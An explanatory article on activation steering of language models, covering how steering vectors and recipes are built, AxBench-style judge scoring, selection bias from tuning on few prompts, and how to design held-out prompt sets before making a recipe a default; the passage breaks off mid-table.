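# Held-out prompts and human review before promoting a steering recipe

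## What a steering recipe is and what promoting it means

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by editing the numbers it computes while generating text. It doesn't change the model's weights or the prompt. Researchers have used it to make models refuse harmful requests, flatter less, answer more honestly or keep bringing up a chosen topic.

A steering recipe is one complete set of choices for steering a model: which direction to push in, at what point in the model, how hard, and on which words. People usually find a recipe by trying many and keeping the one with the best automated score on a small set of prompts. The chosen recipe tends to look better than it is, an effect called selection bias. Before promoting the recipe to a default, it therefore makes sense to score it on held-out prompts, which were not used to build or choose it, and to have people read what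 the steered model writes.

### The steering operation

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, typically thousands, called the token's activation. The model is a stack of layers. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives the standard arithmetic, in which each layer computes two updates and adds them to the list. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the second from a small network (the MLP) that works on one token at a time. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

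Since the layers work by adding, an outsider can add something too. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the operation in a form equivalent to

h' = h + αv

where h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector (a direction that makes some behaviour or concept more likely) and α is the steering strength. Other papers call α the coefficient, multiplier or factor. All later layers then compute from h' instead of h.

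The most common way to get v is to take a difference of means. This involves running the model on a group of prompts that show the target behaviour and a group that do not, averaging the activations for each group, and subtracting the second average from the first.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers and the target were a formal tone. Two formal prompts give (3, 1) and (5, 3), with mean (4, 2). Two casual prompts give (1, 1) and (1, 3), with mean (1, 2). The steering vector is the difference between the means, (4, 2) − (1, 2) = (3, 0). The second number varies within each group but averages 2 in both, so it cancels.

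A new prompt produces h = (2, 3). A strength of 1 moves it to (5, 3), 0.5 moves it to (3.5, 3), and −1 moves it to (−1, 3), away from formality. A strength of 20 moves it to (62, 3), which is so far from anything the model produced on the four original prompts that there is little reason to expect sensible text.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference of means to Larsen and colleagues, who used it in 2016 to steer an image-generating model. Turner and colleagues later built a vector for a language model from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and Rimsky and colleagues averaged over many pairs.

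### The choices that make up a recipe

The formula has three symbols in it, but a working recipe contains a good many more decisions than that.

The construction prompts come first because v includes any average difference between the two groups, including unintended ones. Suppose the formal prompts in the toy example had also been longer, the second number increased with length, and the means were (4, 4) and (1, 2). Then v would be (3, 2), and using it to steer towards formality would also steer towards length.

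This choice has a large effect in real models. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) changed only which text, and which tokens within it, the activations came from, and kept each source's best result over the same grid of layers and strengths. Average success across three models ranged from 0.198, for activations averaged over the tokens of answers that already displayed the behaviour, to 0.476, for activations from the last token of a prompt that asked for it, just before the answer began.

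Next comes the layer. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, warn that steering at a badly chosen layer can be worse than not steering at all. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, report a mild case of this. They picked layers by how cleanly the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector, which usually worked well. For sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, however, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.86 without steering to 0.82 with it. (With 50 test questions, that is two answers.)

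Strength (α) is the setting people tune most. Steering has no effect when α is too low and ruins the text when it is too high. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove in a simplified model that the probability of most tokens rises to a peak as α grows and then falls, and they find the same pattern in experiments on real language models. Where the peak falls depends on the context, so a strength that suits one set of prompts may be too weak or too strong for the next.

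A value of α also means little without the length of the activation being steered. If v has length 1, setting α to 1 adds a vector 20% as long as an activation of length 5, but only 2% as long as an activation of length 50. Activation lengths vary widely between layers and models, so *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) expresses strength as a fraction of the current activation's length.

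A steering recipe also specifies which tokens to steer, whether every token including the prompt, only the tokens the model generates, or just a few. Across four models and five tasks, Zhu and Zhu found that steering a short span starting at the last prompt token, sometimes that token alone, often kept much of the effect and did less damage to general abilities.

The edit can also be a clamp instead of an addition. Adding shifts every activation by the same amount, while clamping sets the component along the steering direction to a fixed value. In the toy example, adding v to an activation of (4, 2) gives (7, 2), while clamping its first number at 4 leaves it unchanged.

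The evidence on whether adding or clamping works better is mixed. Wu and colleagues compared the two using directions from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that split activations into many candidate directions. Adding averaged 0.165 on their 0-to-2 score, and clamping averaged 0.088. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a method related to clamping that moves an activation to a target value only if it falls below a threshold. This method preserved general capabilities better than uniform addition. The studies differed in their models, directions and aims, so neither settles which method is better for a new recipe.

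The last part of the recipe is the decoding settings, which govern how the model picks each token from its probabilities. Temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one, which greedy decoding always picks. A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again. These settings affect the scores. For example, strong steering can produce repetitive text, and a repetition penalty can suppress that symptom. Wu and colleagues left the temperature at 1.0 and used no penalty because they considered this closer to how people ordinarily use models, and they say many steering papers do otherwise.

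A steering recipe can be short. The one in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a difference of means scaled to length 1, added at layer 40 at every token position, with greedy decoding. The experiment varies the steering strength, α, and includes a run at α = 0 to show what the same set-up produces without steering.

"Steering recipe" is a convenient label for all this, not a standard technical term. The nearest published equivalent is probably Herbster and colleagues' "operating point", which covers layer, coefficient and steering position. Ye and colleagues use the word "recipe" loosely for a common way of collecting activations.

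Someone can tune each of these choices to a score. Hundia and colleagues searched 22 layers and 5 strengths, or 110 steered runs for each behaviour in each model. With three candidate sets of construction prompts, two options for token positions and a choice between adding and clamping, there would be 3 × 22 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 1,320 recipes. Nobody is going to read the outputs of that many recipes, so people choose among them by an automated score.

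### The AxBench score

AxBench, the benchmark that Wu and colleagues built, supplies the scoring scheme that several later steering papers reuse. The steered model answers an ordinary instruction, and an LLM judge (a second language model with written scoring instructions, and a fallible one) gives the answer three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2:

- The concept score rates how well the answer incorporates the target concept. A 1 means that the concept is there but minimal or awkward.
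- The instruction score rates how closely the answer relates to the instruction. It concerns topic only, so a wrong answer on the right topic can still earn a 2.
- The fluency score rates how natural the language is, whatever the content.

Wu and colleagues first used a single prompt to get one overall rating from the judge. That rating usually didn't reflect a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. They needed the fluency score because, without it, a model can score well with disconnected fragments that mention both the concept and the topic.

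The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, write it out, with C, I and F for concept, instruction and fluency:

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), with O = 0 if any of the three is 0.

Ratings of 2, 2 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 2. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0 by the special rule. The table compares these results with the ordinary averages.

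| Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

The last row shows the scores an unsteered model normally gets for a fluent, on-topic answer with no trace of the concept. The ordinary average would give this answer 1.33, so a tuner who maximised that average might well choose no steering at all. The harmonic mean prevents this by giving the answer 0, because its concept score is 0.

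The drawback is that a single answer can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, and one rating that drops from 1 to 0 reduces the answer's score to 0.

The order of averaging also affects the score. Yang and colleagues compute the combined score, a harmonic mean, for each answer and then average over answers. If one answer is rated 2, 2, 0 and another 0, 2, 2, each scores 0, so their average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 2 and 1, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. Two teams with identical outputs could therefore report different scores if they averaged in a different order.

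Average scores are typically well below the maximum of 2. In the AxBench results, difference-of-means steering averaged 0.239, and prompting the model to include the concept averaged 0.894.

### Three roles for prompts, and the decision to promote

This process uses prompts for three purposes. Construction prompts are for computing or training the steering vector. Selection prompts are for comparing candidate recipes and choosing settings. Held-out prompts are only for scoring the recipe once its settings are fixed.

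For multiple-choice questions, Hundia and colleagues use the standard machine-learning split. They build the vector from 300 training examples for each behaviour, choose settings on 50 validation examples, and use 50 test examples only to report accuracy. Wu and colleagues sample only ten instructions for each concept. They try 14 strengths, pick the best one on five of the instructions, and evaluate it on the other five.

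Papers do not always separate selection prompts from held-out prompts this clearly. When Nguyen and colleagues say that their way of choosing a layer needs no "held-out validation", they mean that it needs no selection prompts. Yang and colleagues choose one strength for each method using the full set of English evaluation prompts, and they acknowledge that this may make the chosen setting look somewhat too good. A prompt is therefore a selection prompt if its score could have influenced a setting, whatever the file is called.

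Promoting a candidate recipe means making it the default in a product, a shared library or a team's later experiments. This is a bigger step than reporting a good result, because other people will then apply the recipe to prompts that nobody chose for the purpose, and most of them will never rerun the comparison that led to its promotion.

Promotion applies to the whole recipe. Testing a vector at layer 15 with greedy decoding does not support promoting it at layer 20 or at a temperature of 1.0. Changing any setting after the test creates a new candidate, which needs its own test.

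The order of work is this:

1. Build the steering vector from the construction prompts.
2. Select the settings on the selection prompts.
3. Freeze the recipe, with every setting written down.
4. Score the frozen recipe on the held-out prompts.
5. Read the outputs.
6. Decide whether to promote it.

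## Choosing settings on a few prompts: how false gains arise

False gains can arise at step 2, when people compare candidate recipes on the selection prompts. Different prompts favour different settings, so with only a few prompts, the winner depends partly on which ones happen to be in the set.

In one attempt to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct talk about the Eiffel Tower, a steering strength of 8 worked well on the question "Who are you?", and the model claimed to be a large metal structure. At 11, the same question produced repetitive gibberish. When the prompt asked for ideas for starting a business, 8 had no obvious effect, while 11 produced a clear mention of the tower. Someone who tested only one of these prompts would choose a strength that failed on the other, and would overestimate how well it works.

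### Why the winner's score is too high

Selection bias appears even when the candidates are equally good. Suppose two recipes each score 0 on half of all prompts and 2 on the other half, independently of each other, so both have a true average of 1. A team tries both on a single prompt and keeps the one that scores higher. The four equally likely outcomes are (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2), so the winner's score averages 1.5. On fresh prompts, the winner averages 1. If the team had chosen using two prompts, the winner's average on them would be expected to be 1.375, which is closer to the truth but still too high.

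The same reasoning works for any number of settings and prompts. Take k settings with the same true quality q, and write the score of setting j on prompt i as

s_ij = q + p_i + e_ij

Here p_i is how much easier or harder than usual prompt i is for every setting. The residual e_ij combines how well setting j happens to suit prompt i with chance variation in generating and judging the answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of a setting's scores across prompts, and ρ the correlation between two settings' scores on the same prompt. The shared term p_i accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance, so e_ij has a standard deviation of σ√(1−ρ).

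Averaging over n prompts divides that standard deviation by √n. The average of p_i is the same for every setting, so it has no influence on which one wins. The winner is the setting with the largest average e. If those averages are roughly normal, the selection bias is

bias ≈ m_k × σ√(1−ρ) / √n

where m_k is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). It is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, and about 1.70 for 14, the number of strengths that AxBench tries.

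Suppose, for illustration, that σ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5. Neither value was measured, but 0.8 is possible for a score between 0 and 2, whose standard deviation cannot exceed 1. σ√(1−ρ) is then about 0.57. With five prompts, dividing by √5 gives 0.25, and multiplying by 1.70 gives a bias of 0.43. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, including the 110 settings that Hundia and colleagues searched and the hypothetical search over 1,320 recipes.

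| Settings compared (k) | m_k | Bias, 5 prompts | Bias, 50 prompts | Bias, 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 1.70 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 110 | 2.54 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 1,320 | 3.32 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The number of prompts affects the bias more than the number of settings does. Testing 1,320 settings instead of 14, a 94-fold increase, only about doubles the bias, but the bias more than triples when the number of prompts falls from 50 to five.

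Comparisons between methods are unfair when one has more settings to choose from than another. Telling the model to include a concept involves no steering strength, so its score on five prompts has no selection bias. A steering method with the same true quality and 14 strengths to choose from would look 0.43 better on those prompts. One with 110 settings would gain another 0.21 only because there are more settings to choose from.

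The same thing happens when a team looks to replace its current default recipe. Suppose it tries 14 new candidates on 50 prompts and none is actually better than the default. The best candidate will still beat the default by 0.14 on average. If the team promotes a new recipe every month on that evidence, it can report steady progress for a year without improving quality.

The formula gives a bias close to the worst case. Real settings differ in quality, which can only reduce the bias, because luck never inflates the winner's score by more than it inflates the luckiest candidate's. Neighbouring strengths also tend to produce similar answers, so their scores rise and fall together. With ρ = 0.9 instead of 0.5, the bias for 14 settings on five prompts would be 0.19 instead of 0.43. The normal approximation is also rough at five prompts, especially for a combined score that can take only five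 values.

When the settings do differ, choosing on few prompts can also select the wrong one, because a worse setting may score highest by chance. Retesting the chosen setting on fresh prompts corrects its score but doesn't identify a better setting that was already rejected.

### How steering studies choose a strength

Published studies differ in whether they report scores on prompts that were also used to choose the settings. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that sparse autoencoder directions selected and labelled by a supervised procedure steer much better than AxBench suggested. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, study how models arrange related concepts in activation space and use steering scores mainly to check that their vectors represent the right concepts.

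| Study | Prompts | Strengths tried | Did the scored prompts help to choose the strength? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 10 per concept | 14 | No. Five choose and the other five score |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | 20 per direction | 20 | No. Each choice gets its score from prompts left out of it |
| Yang and colleagues | All English evaluation prompts | Varies by method | Yes, for the English scores |
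| Cowley and colleagues | 12 | 15 | Yes |
| *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, on AxBench | 10 per concept | 11 | Yes |

Wu and colleagues choose each steering strength on five prompts and score it on five others. They do this separately for each method and concept, so they repeat the split thousands of times. With so few prompts, the split is essential. Even if σ is only 0.5, the formula gives a bias of 0.27 for 14 strengths, which is more than the 0.239 that difference-of-means steering averaged in their results. Without the split, the bias would also have inflated every steering method's score relative to prompting, which has no strength to choose.

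A strength selected on five prompts will often not be the best one. The published scores show what a method achieves after that limited tuning, and more careful tuning might raise them. The averages are still reasonably reliable because they cover 500 concepts, or 2,500 scored answers for each method at each layer. A team promoting a single recipe for a single concept doesn't have an average over many concepts. With σ = 0.8, the mean of five held-out answers has a standard error of 0.36, which is far too large to tell a good recipe from a mediocre one.

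Jørgensen and Hansen use cross-validation so that they can use every prompt for both choosing a strength and scoring it. For each direction, they take 20 random instructions and try 20 strengths, from 100 to 575 in steps of 25. They divide the instructions into four groups of five, choose the strength on three groups and score it on the fourth, and repeat this until they have used each group for scoring. No answer counts towards the score of a strength that it helped to choose. They repeat the procedure with ten different divisions and average the results.

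Repeating the divisions makes the result depend less on which instructions end up in which group, but there are still only 20 instructions. Different divisions can also select different steering strengths, so the average describes the tuning procedure rather than any one strength. Anyone who wants to promote a recipe still has to choose one strength and test it.

The two authors apply the same caution to their own method. They tuned the settings of its labelling procedure on one layer of the model and seven of their eleven Stack Exchange forums (question-and-answer sites on topics such as law and cooking), and kept a second layer and the other four forums out of that tuning. However, their account of AxBench appears to contain a mistake. They write that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features, but the AxBench paper describes choosing a strength separately for each concept. Individual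 tuning is therefore not a difference between the two studies and can't explain the better results.

**One strength for everything.** The bias that Yang and colleagues acknowledge should be small. For each method, they choose the one strength with the best average over all of its concepts and prompts, so n is large. With 500 concepts and even just one prompt for each, the formula gives 0.04 for 14 strengths. They use the same strength in their tests in other languages, and the results of those tests don't affect the choice.

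Even a small selection bias can skew the comparison between methods. The measure of how well steering carries over is a method's gain in the other languages divided by its gain in English. If selection made the English gain slightly too large, this ratio is slightly too small. That puts methods with a tuned strength at a disadvantage but doesn't affect plain prompting.

**The best score over all strengths.** Cowley and colleagues build each steering vector from 72 prompts and test it on 12 others, which they describe as held-out data. The 12 prompts are held out from construction, but each vector's score is its maximum over 15 strengths on those prompts, so they are selection prompts in the sense used here. Under the earlier assumptions, the bias is about 0.28. For their two larger models, they use only nine strengths and six test prompts, and the bias would be about 0.34.

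To compare models, the paper sensibly re-scores the first model on the same reduced set, so a similar bias should affect all three. Some results are free of this bias. For example, at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, 153 of 400 temperature-related vectors scored 0 at every strength tried, and picking the best strength cannot have caused that. Inflated steering scores would do little harm to the paper, because its main findings concern geometry and hold up when the weakest vectors are removed, but they would do more harm to someone who copied the procedure to choose a default.

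*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses a procedure that is harder to classify. Its method, CCS, filters the steering vector to remove directions in which other concepts also vary. The filter has two settings, chosen by three-fold cross-validation. Each fold selects a pair of values, and CCS uses the pair that the majority selected. Cross-validation ordinarily gives a fair score because each fold's choice is tested on prompts that weren't used to make it. But a majority vote combines the three choices into one, so every prompt has influenced the final settings.

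The authors then choose the best-scoring of 11 strengths, and they state that they did not cross-validate this choice. For TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answering, they instead choose the strength separately in each fold. Their description of the AxBench evaluation prompts lists only the benchmark's ten instructions per concept. With 11 strengths and ten prompts, the formula again gives about 0.28.

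Averaging over 50 concepts doesn't remove this bias. Averaging reduces ordinary noise because some concepts score too high and others too low. Here, each concept's setting is chosen because it scored best, so its score is too high on average for every concept.

The advantage of CCS may still be real. The rival methods' scores also come from their best strength, so much of the bias should cancel. But CCS still has the advantage of more settings to tune. On AxBench with Gemma-2-9B, the paper reports a score of 0.53 for the strongest rival steering method. CCS scored 0.84 with full tuning and 0.70 with both filter settings fixed at common values. So a bit more than half of the lead remains without tuning the filter, provided that nobody chose the common values by looking at the same scores. The other 0.14 could be a real benefit of tuning, selection bias, or some of each. Human raters put the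 methods in the same order as the automated judge, but they read answers generated with the fully tuned settings, so their ratings don't show which explanation is right.

### A strength tuned on 50 prompts and tested on 400

The experimenters later tuned the steering strength properly in the Eiffel Tower experiment from the start of this section, which allows a before-and-after comparison. Their idea came from Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024, in which a steered model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. To try to reproduce this effect in a small open model, they used a sparse-autoencoder direction for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15 of 32.

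They randomly split about 800 ordinary instructions into two halves, one for tuning and one for the final evaluation. The LLM judge, another open model called GPT-OSS, gave the three AxBench ratings. For the first sweep over strengths, they used 50 prompts and allowed answers of up to 256 tokens.

Low strengths left the model's behaviour unchanged. Over a narrow range of higher strengths, the concept score rose while the instruction and fluency scores dropped abruptly. At still higher strengths, the model wrote almost nothing but repeated E's, and the concept score fell too. The combined score was highest at a strength of about half the typical activation length at that layer. The curve of combined scores was very noisy even with 50 prompts, which the experimenters attributed to the coarse ratings and to randomness in generation.

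They then ran the chosen strength on 400 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens.

| | Sweep (50 prompts, up to 256 tokens) | Larger test (400 prompts, up to 512 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | about 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Instruction | about 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Fluency | about 1.0 | 0.78 |
| Combined | about 0.45 | 0.44 |

The combined score barely changed. There are good reasons to expect only a small drop here, even if the argument about selection bias is right.

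The experimenters tuned only one number, and most of its values were obviously bad. Selection bias comes from choosing among settings that perform about equally well, and only the few strengths inside the narrow useful range could have scored highest. Suppose there were three such strengths. An answer's combined score is either 0 or between 1 and 2, so an average of 0.44 implies a standard deviation between 0.50 and 0.83. With ρ = 0.5, the formula then gives a bias of only 0.04 to 0.07.

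A bias that small would be hard to detect anyway, because the same range of standard deviations gives the 50-prompt average a standard error of 0.07 to 0.12. The selected strength's score could have been 0.05 too high on average, and chance variation in the prompts drawn could have hidden this completely.

Answer length also changed, which makes the result harder to interpret. Longer answers give the model more room to mention the tower and to repeat itself, which fits the rise in the concept score and the fall in fluency. These two runs can't separate the effect of length from the effect of different prompts. The combined score may have stayed steady because two real changes cancelled out, so the experiment is weak evidence that selection bias is small, even in this case. A cleaner test would have kept the length the same.

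On the 400 prompts, an unsteered model directly instructed to mention the Eiffel Tower scored 1.67, against 0.44 for steering. Selection bias could not plausibly create or close a gap that large.

The experimenters then used the same 400 prompts as the larger test to compare adding the direction with clamping it. They adopted clamping because it raised the concept score without hurting the other two scores. The prompts had now helped to choose a setting, so they were no longer held out. This hardly matters here, because the formula gives a bias of less than 0.02 for a choice between two options on 400 prompts. But a team that keeps making such choices on its evaluation prompts will gradually turn them into another tuning set.

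The experimenters then lowered the temperature and added a repetition penalty, which improved fluency, and tried steering along two or eight directions at once. With eight strengths to set, testing every combination of five values each would take 390,625 runs. They instead used Bayesian optimisation, a search method that fits a smooth surface to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next settings. Each trial was a single answer to a single prompt, so some bad settings were bound to score well by chance.

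They used two safeguards against this that are worth copying. They chose the best setting so far by the fitted surface's rating rather than by the best raw score in a single trial, and every five steps they retested the current favourite. Both measures reduce the chance of choosing a setting because of one lucky answer. The extra directions brought only a marginal improvement over one direction. They suggested that the directions might be redundant, or that the noisy score had kept the search from finding the true optimum.

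### When the vector itself fits too few prompts

A recipe can also fail on new prompts because its steering vector overfits the prompts used to build it, picking up their accidental features along with the target behaviour. This overfitting makes the vector itself worse, whereas selection bias only makes the recipe's score too high.

In the toy example from the previous section, two prompts of each kind gave a steering vector of (3, 0). Suppose we had only one of each. With the formal prompt at (3, 1) and the casual one at (1, 3), the vector is (2, −2). With the other two, at (5, 3) and (1, 1), it is (4, 2). Both point towards formality, but (2, −2) also lowers the second number, while (4, 2) raises it. The two vectors are meant to represent the same thing, yet the angle between them is about 72 degrees.

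Real activations have thousands of numbers instead of two, so far more of them might fail to cancel. Braun and colleagues found in 2025 that steering vectors built from 5 to 30 samples vary widely. A team that builds one vector from ten examples therefore has one draw from a broad range of possible vectors, and can't tell from that vector alone whether the draw was lucky.

Adding examples makes accidental patterns less likely, but it doesn't correct a construction set that is lopsided by design. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested the effect of such a set on ten AxBench concepts. It sorted instructions into five topic groups and built two construction sets of equal size for each concept. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90% of its examples from a single group. For a simple vector, calculated as a concept's mean activation minus the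 average over all concepts, the combined score was 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the lopsided set. The vector from the lopsided set pointed mostly towards the over-represented topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.849 to that topic's direction (1 would mean they were parallel).

CCS scored 0.543 with the lopsided set, a loss of only 12%. That is a good result, but it comes from a small test that its inventors designed to show this strength. The simple vector's loss is more useful to anyone building a recipe, because it happened even though there was enough data.

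A vector built from only a few examples can still work well. Yang and colleagues found that difference-of-means vectors built this way keep a relatively large share of their full effect on average. Individual vectors may vary widely, but the result suggests that a small construction set is often good enough to be worth trying. Researchers have even optimised vectors on a single prompt, adjusting the vector directly until the model's response changes in the desired way, and some of these vectors also work on other prompts.

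A few extra runs are enough to tell overfitting from selection bias. One test for overfitting is to fix the layer and strength in advance, build the vector several times from different subsets of the construction prompts, and score every version on the same fresh prompts. If the scores vary a lot, the vector depends too heavily on which examples went into it. To test for selection bias, evaluators can keep one vector and compare the winning setting's score on the selection prompts with its score on held-out prompts, using the same answer length, judge and decoding settings for both. A vector that overfits needs more or better-balanced construction prompts, while an inflated score only needs to be measured again on prompts that weren't used to choose the setting.

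## Writing held-out prompts that cover the recipe's use

A held-out score is a fair estimate only for prompts like those in the held-out set. Suppose a team collects 200 customer questions about billing, tunes on 100 of them and scores the frozen recipe on the rest. The score will be a fair estimate for billing questions, but it doesn't measure how the recipe performs on questions in Spanish or on the tenth turn of a conversation, because the 200 questions include neither.

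### What a random split leaves out

A random split of the prompts produces two similar halves, so a situation missing from one is usually missing from both. The split tests whether the recipe works with new wording, but a recipe can pass that test and still fail in a new situation. Adding more prompts from the same pool doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate more precise for situations the pool already covers, such as billing questions.

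A pool of prompts can be narrower than its size suggests. For its emotion tests, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses 55 short writing tasks about everyday activities, such as a story about someone going grocery shopping. The authors used an AI tool to expand five seed prompts into 55, then inspected the results. Suppose each seed accounts for 11 of the prompts and someone splits the pool randomly in half. In all but about one split in 2,800, a given held-out prompt would share a seed with at least one selection prompt. A good held-out score would show that the recipe still works on similar everyday tasks, such as a story about laundry instead of shopping.

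Those 55 prompts suit the paper's purpose of comparing steering methods on tasks that don't call for any particular emotion. A team that wanted a "sound sympathetic" recipe for replies to complaints would need different prompts.

### From the intended use to a set of prompts

The alternative is to start from how people will use the recipe and work back to the prompts:

1. Write down the intended use: who will send prompts, what about, in which languages, and how long the conversations run. Include the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator puts before the conversation) and anything the recipe should leave unchanged.
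2. List the dimensions that could change the effect. The usual ones are topic, genre, prompt length, system prompt, language, number of turns, and whether the prompt invites or resists the behaviour.
3. Make a grid from those dimensions and write or collect prompts for its cells.
4. Add off-target prompts, on which the recipe should leave the model's behaviour unchanged.
5. Remove near-duplicates, and sort the remaining prompts into families.
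6. Assign whole families to construction, selection or held-out use, and label every held-out prompt with its group.

A family is a set of prompts with a common origin, such as prompts from the same template or seed, translations of one prompt, questions about the same document, or turns of the same conversation. If "Summarise this invoice for Anna" is a selection prompt, "Summarise this invoice for Ben" can't be a held-out prompt, because both come from the same template.

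Replacing names and numbers with placeholders exposes most templates. To find paraphrases, a team can use a text-embedding model, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers so that software can rank pairs by similarity. This comparison should include the construction prompts too. Someone then reads the most similar pairs and decides which prompts to delete.

The selection prompts should also cover the main groups, because a strength tuned only on billing questions may be wrong for everything else. Keeping a few whole groups out of selection is still useful, as Jørgensen and Hansen did with four of their eleven forums. Scores on those groups come closest to testing the recipe on a situation nobody planned for.

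### A grid for a "be concise" recipe

Suppose a company sells file-storage software. Its help assistant answers customers in English and Spanish, and the company wants a recipe that shortens the answers without leaving out anything the customer needs.

It settles on three topics (billing, installation and lost files), two genres (answering a question and drafting a message), two prompt lengths, two system prompts, two languages and two points in the conversation. A prompt can also encourage a short answer, discourage one or be neutral about length. Covering every combination would take 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 288 cells.

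A much smaller grid starts from one ordinary case and changes one thing at a time. That takes ten groups.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Baseline: billing question, short, standard system prompt, English, first turn, neutral | How do I change the card on my account? |
| Topic: installation | How do I install the app on a second laptop? |
| Topic: lost files | I deleted a shared folder. Can I get it back? |
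| Genre: drafting | Write a message asking my team to update their billing details. |
| Long prompt | A customer pastes in a two-page invoice and asks why the total went up. |
| System prompt that asks for thorough answers | Why was I charged twice this month? |
| Spanish | ¿Puedo pagar por transferencia? |
| Tenth turn | A billing question after nine earlier exchanges |
| Invites the behaviour | In one sentence, what is your refund policy? |
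| Resists the behaviour | Explain every charge on a typical invoice in detail. |

Each group needs several prompts from different families, and how many depends on the size of failure the company wants to detect.

Changing one thing at a time misses failures that occur only when changes are combined. The company can add the combinations it has reason to worry about, such as a Spanish question on the tenth turn, or a system prompt with instructions to answer thoroughly and a user who wants one sentence. That makes 12 groups, still far fewer than 288.

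For the last row of the table, the company has to decide before scoring whether the steered model should give detail when a customer explicitly asks for it. Otherwise, the same long reply could count as a success or a failure depending on who reads it. A sensible rule here is to follow the customer's request, so the recipe passes if the explanation is complete and contains no padding.

The off-target prompts for this recipe would include requests for translations and complete lists, where a shorter output would probably be missing something. They would also include arithmetic, general-knowledge questions and harmful requests that the assistant should refuse.

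### Evidence for the dimensions

Every dimension adds work, and the evidence for some is better than for others.

People noticed early that the effect of steering depends on the prompt. *Experiments in Evaluating Steering Vectors*, a forum post about the small model GPT-2-XL, compared vectors meant to make the model talk about weddings. The vector that ranked third overall did very well on the first test prompt but not on the last. Vectors that fitted the prompt's context generally scored higher.

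In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured this variation using 40 datasets of two-option questions, most of them written by a language model. They split each dataset into 40% for training, 10% for validation and 50% for testing. They steered two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the target behaviour at each strength. They define steerability as the slope of a line fitted to those seven values. A negative slope means that steering has the opposite of its intended effect.

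In several datasets, almost half of the test questions had a negative slope, even though they came from the same pool as the training questions. Some of the variation depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No". The researchers had balanced those labels when they built the vectors, so balancing the construction prompts isn't enough to remove this dependence.

Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system prompt or before the user's question. Datasets that were easy to steer without these instructions tended to stay easy to steer with them. The rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 means the order of the datasets didn't change. A few datasets deviated far from this pattern, though, and steering was weaker on average with the added instructions.

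Vectors also transferred somewhat better between two prompt settings when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both. This is a problem because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it wouldn't otherwise show. It is a good reason to include prompts on which the unsteered model's behaviour is furthest from the target.

The experiment is limited because it used two models that are now old and measured preferences between two answer options, not written replies. Later studies of written replies mostly report averages. On average, the target behaviour often carries over to new kinds of prompt, but the quality of the writing carries over less well.

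**Language.** The clearest example is SteerScope, an evaluation suite in which Yang and colleagues compare 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning. For the language test, they gave the models 20 instructions for each of 50 concepts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The instructions were translations of each other, so a difference between languages couldn't come from the topic. They compared each steered answer with the unsteered model's answer in the same language.

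The table gives four of their results for Gemma-2-2B, on AxBench's 0-to-2 scales. The first figure in each pair is for English and the second averages the other four languages. A-PSR is a trained steering method that imitates the effect of a prompt, and FLAS trains a separate network to make the edits.

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Share of combined-score gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
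| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 92% |
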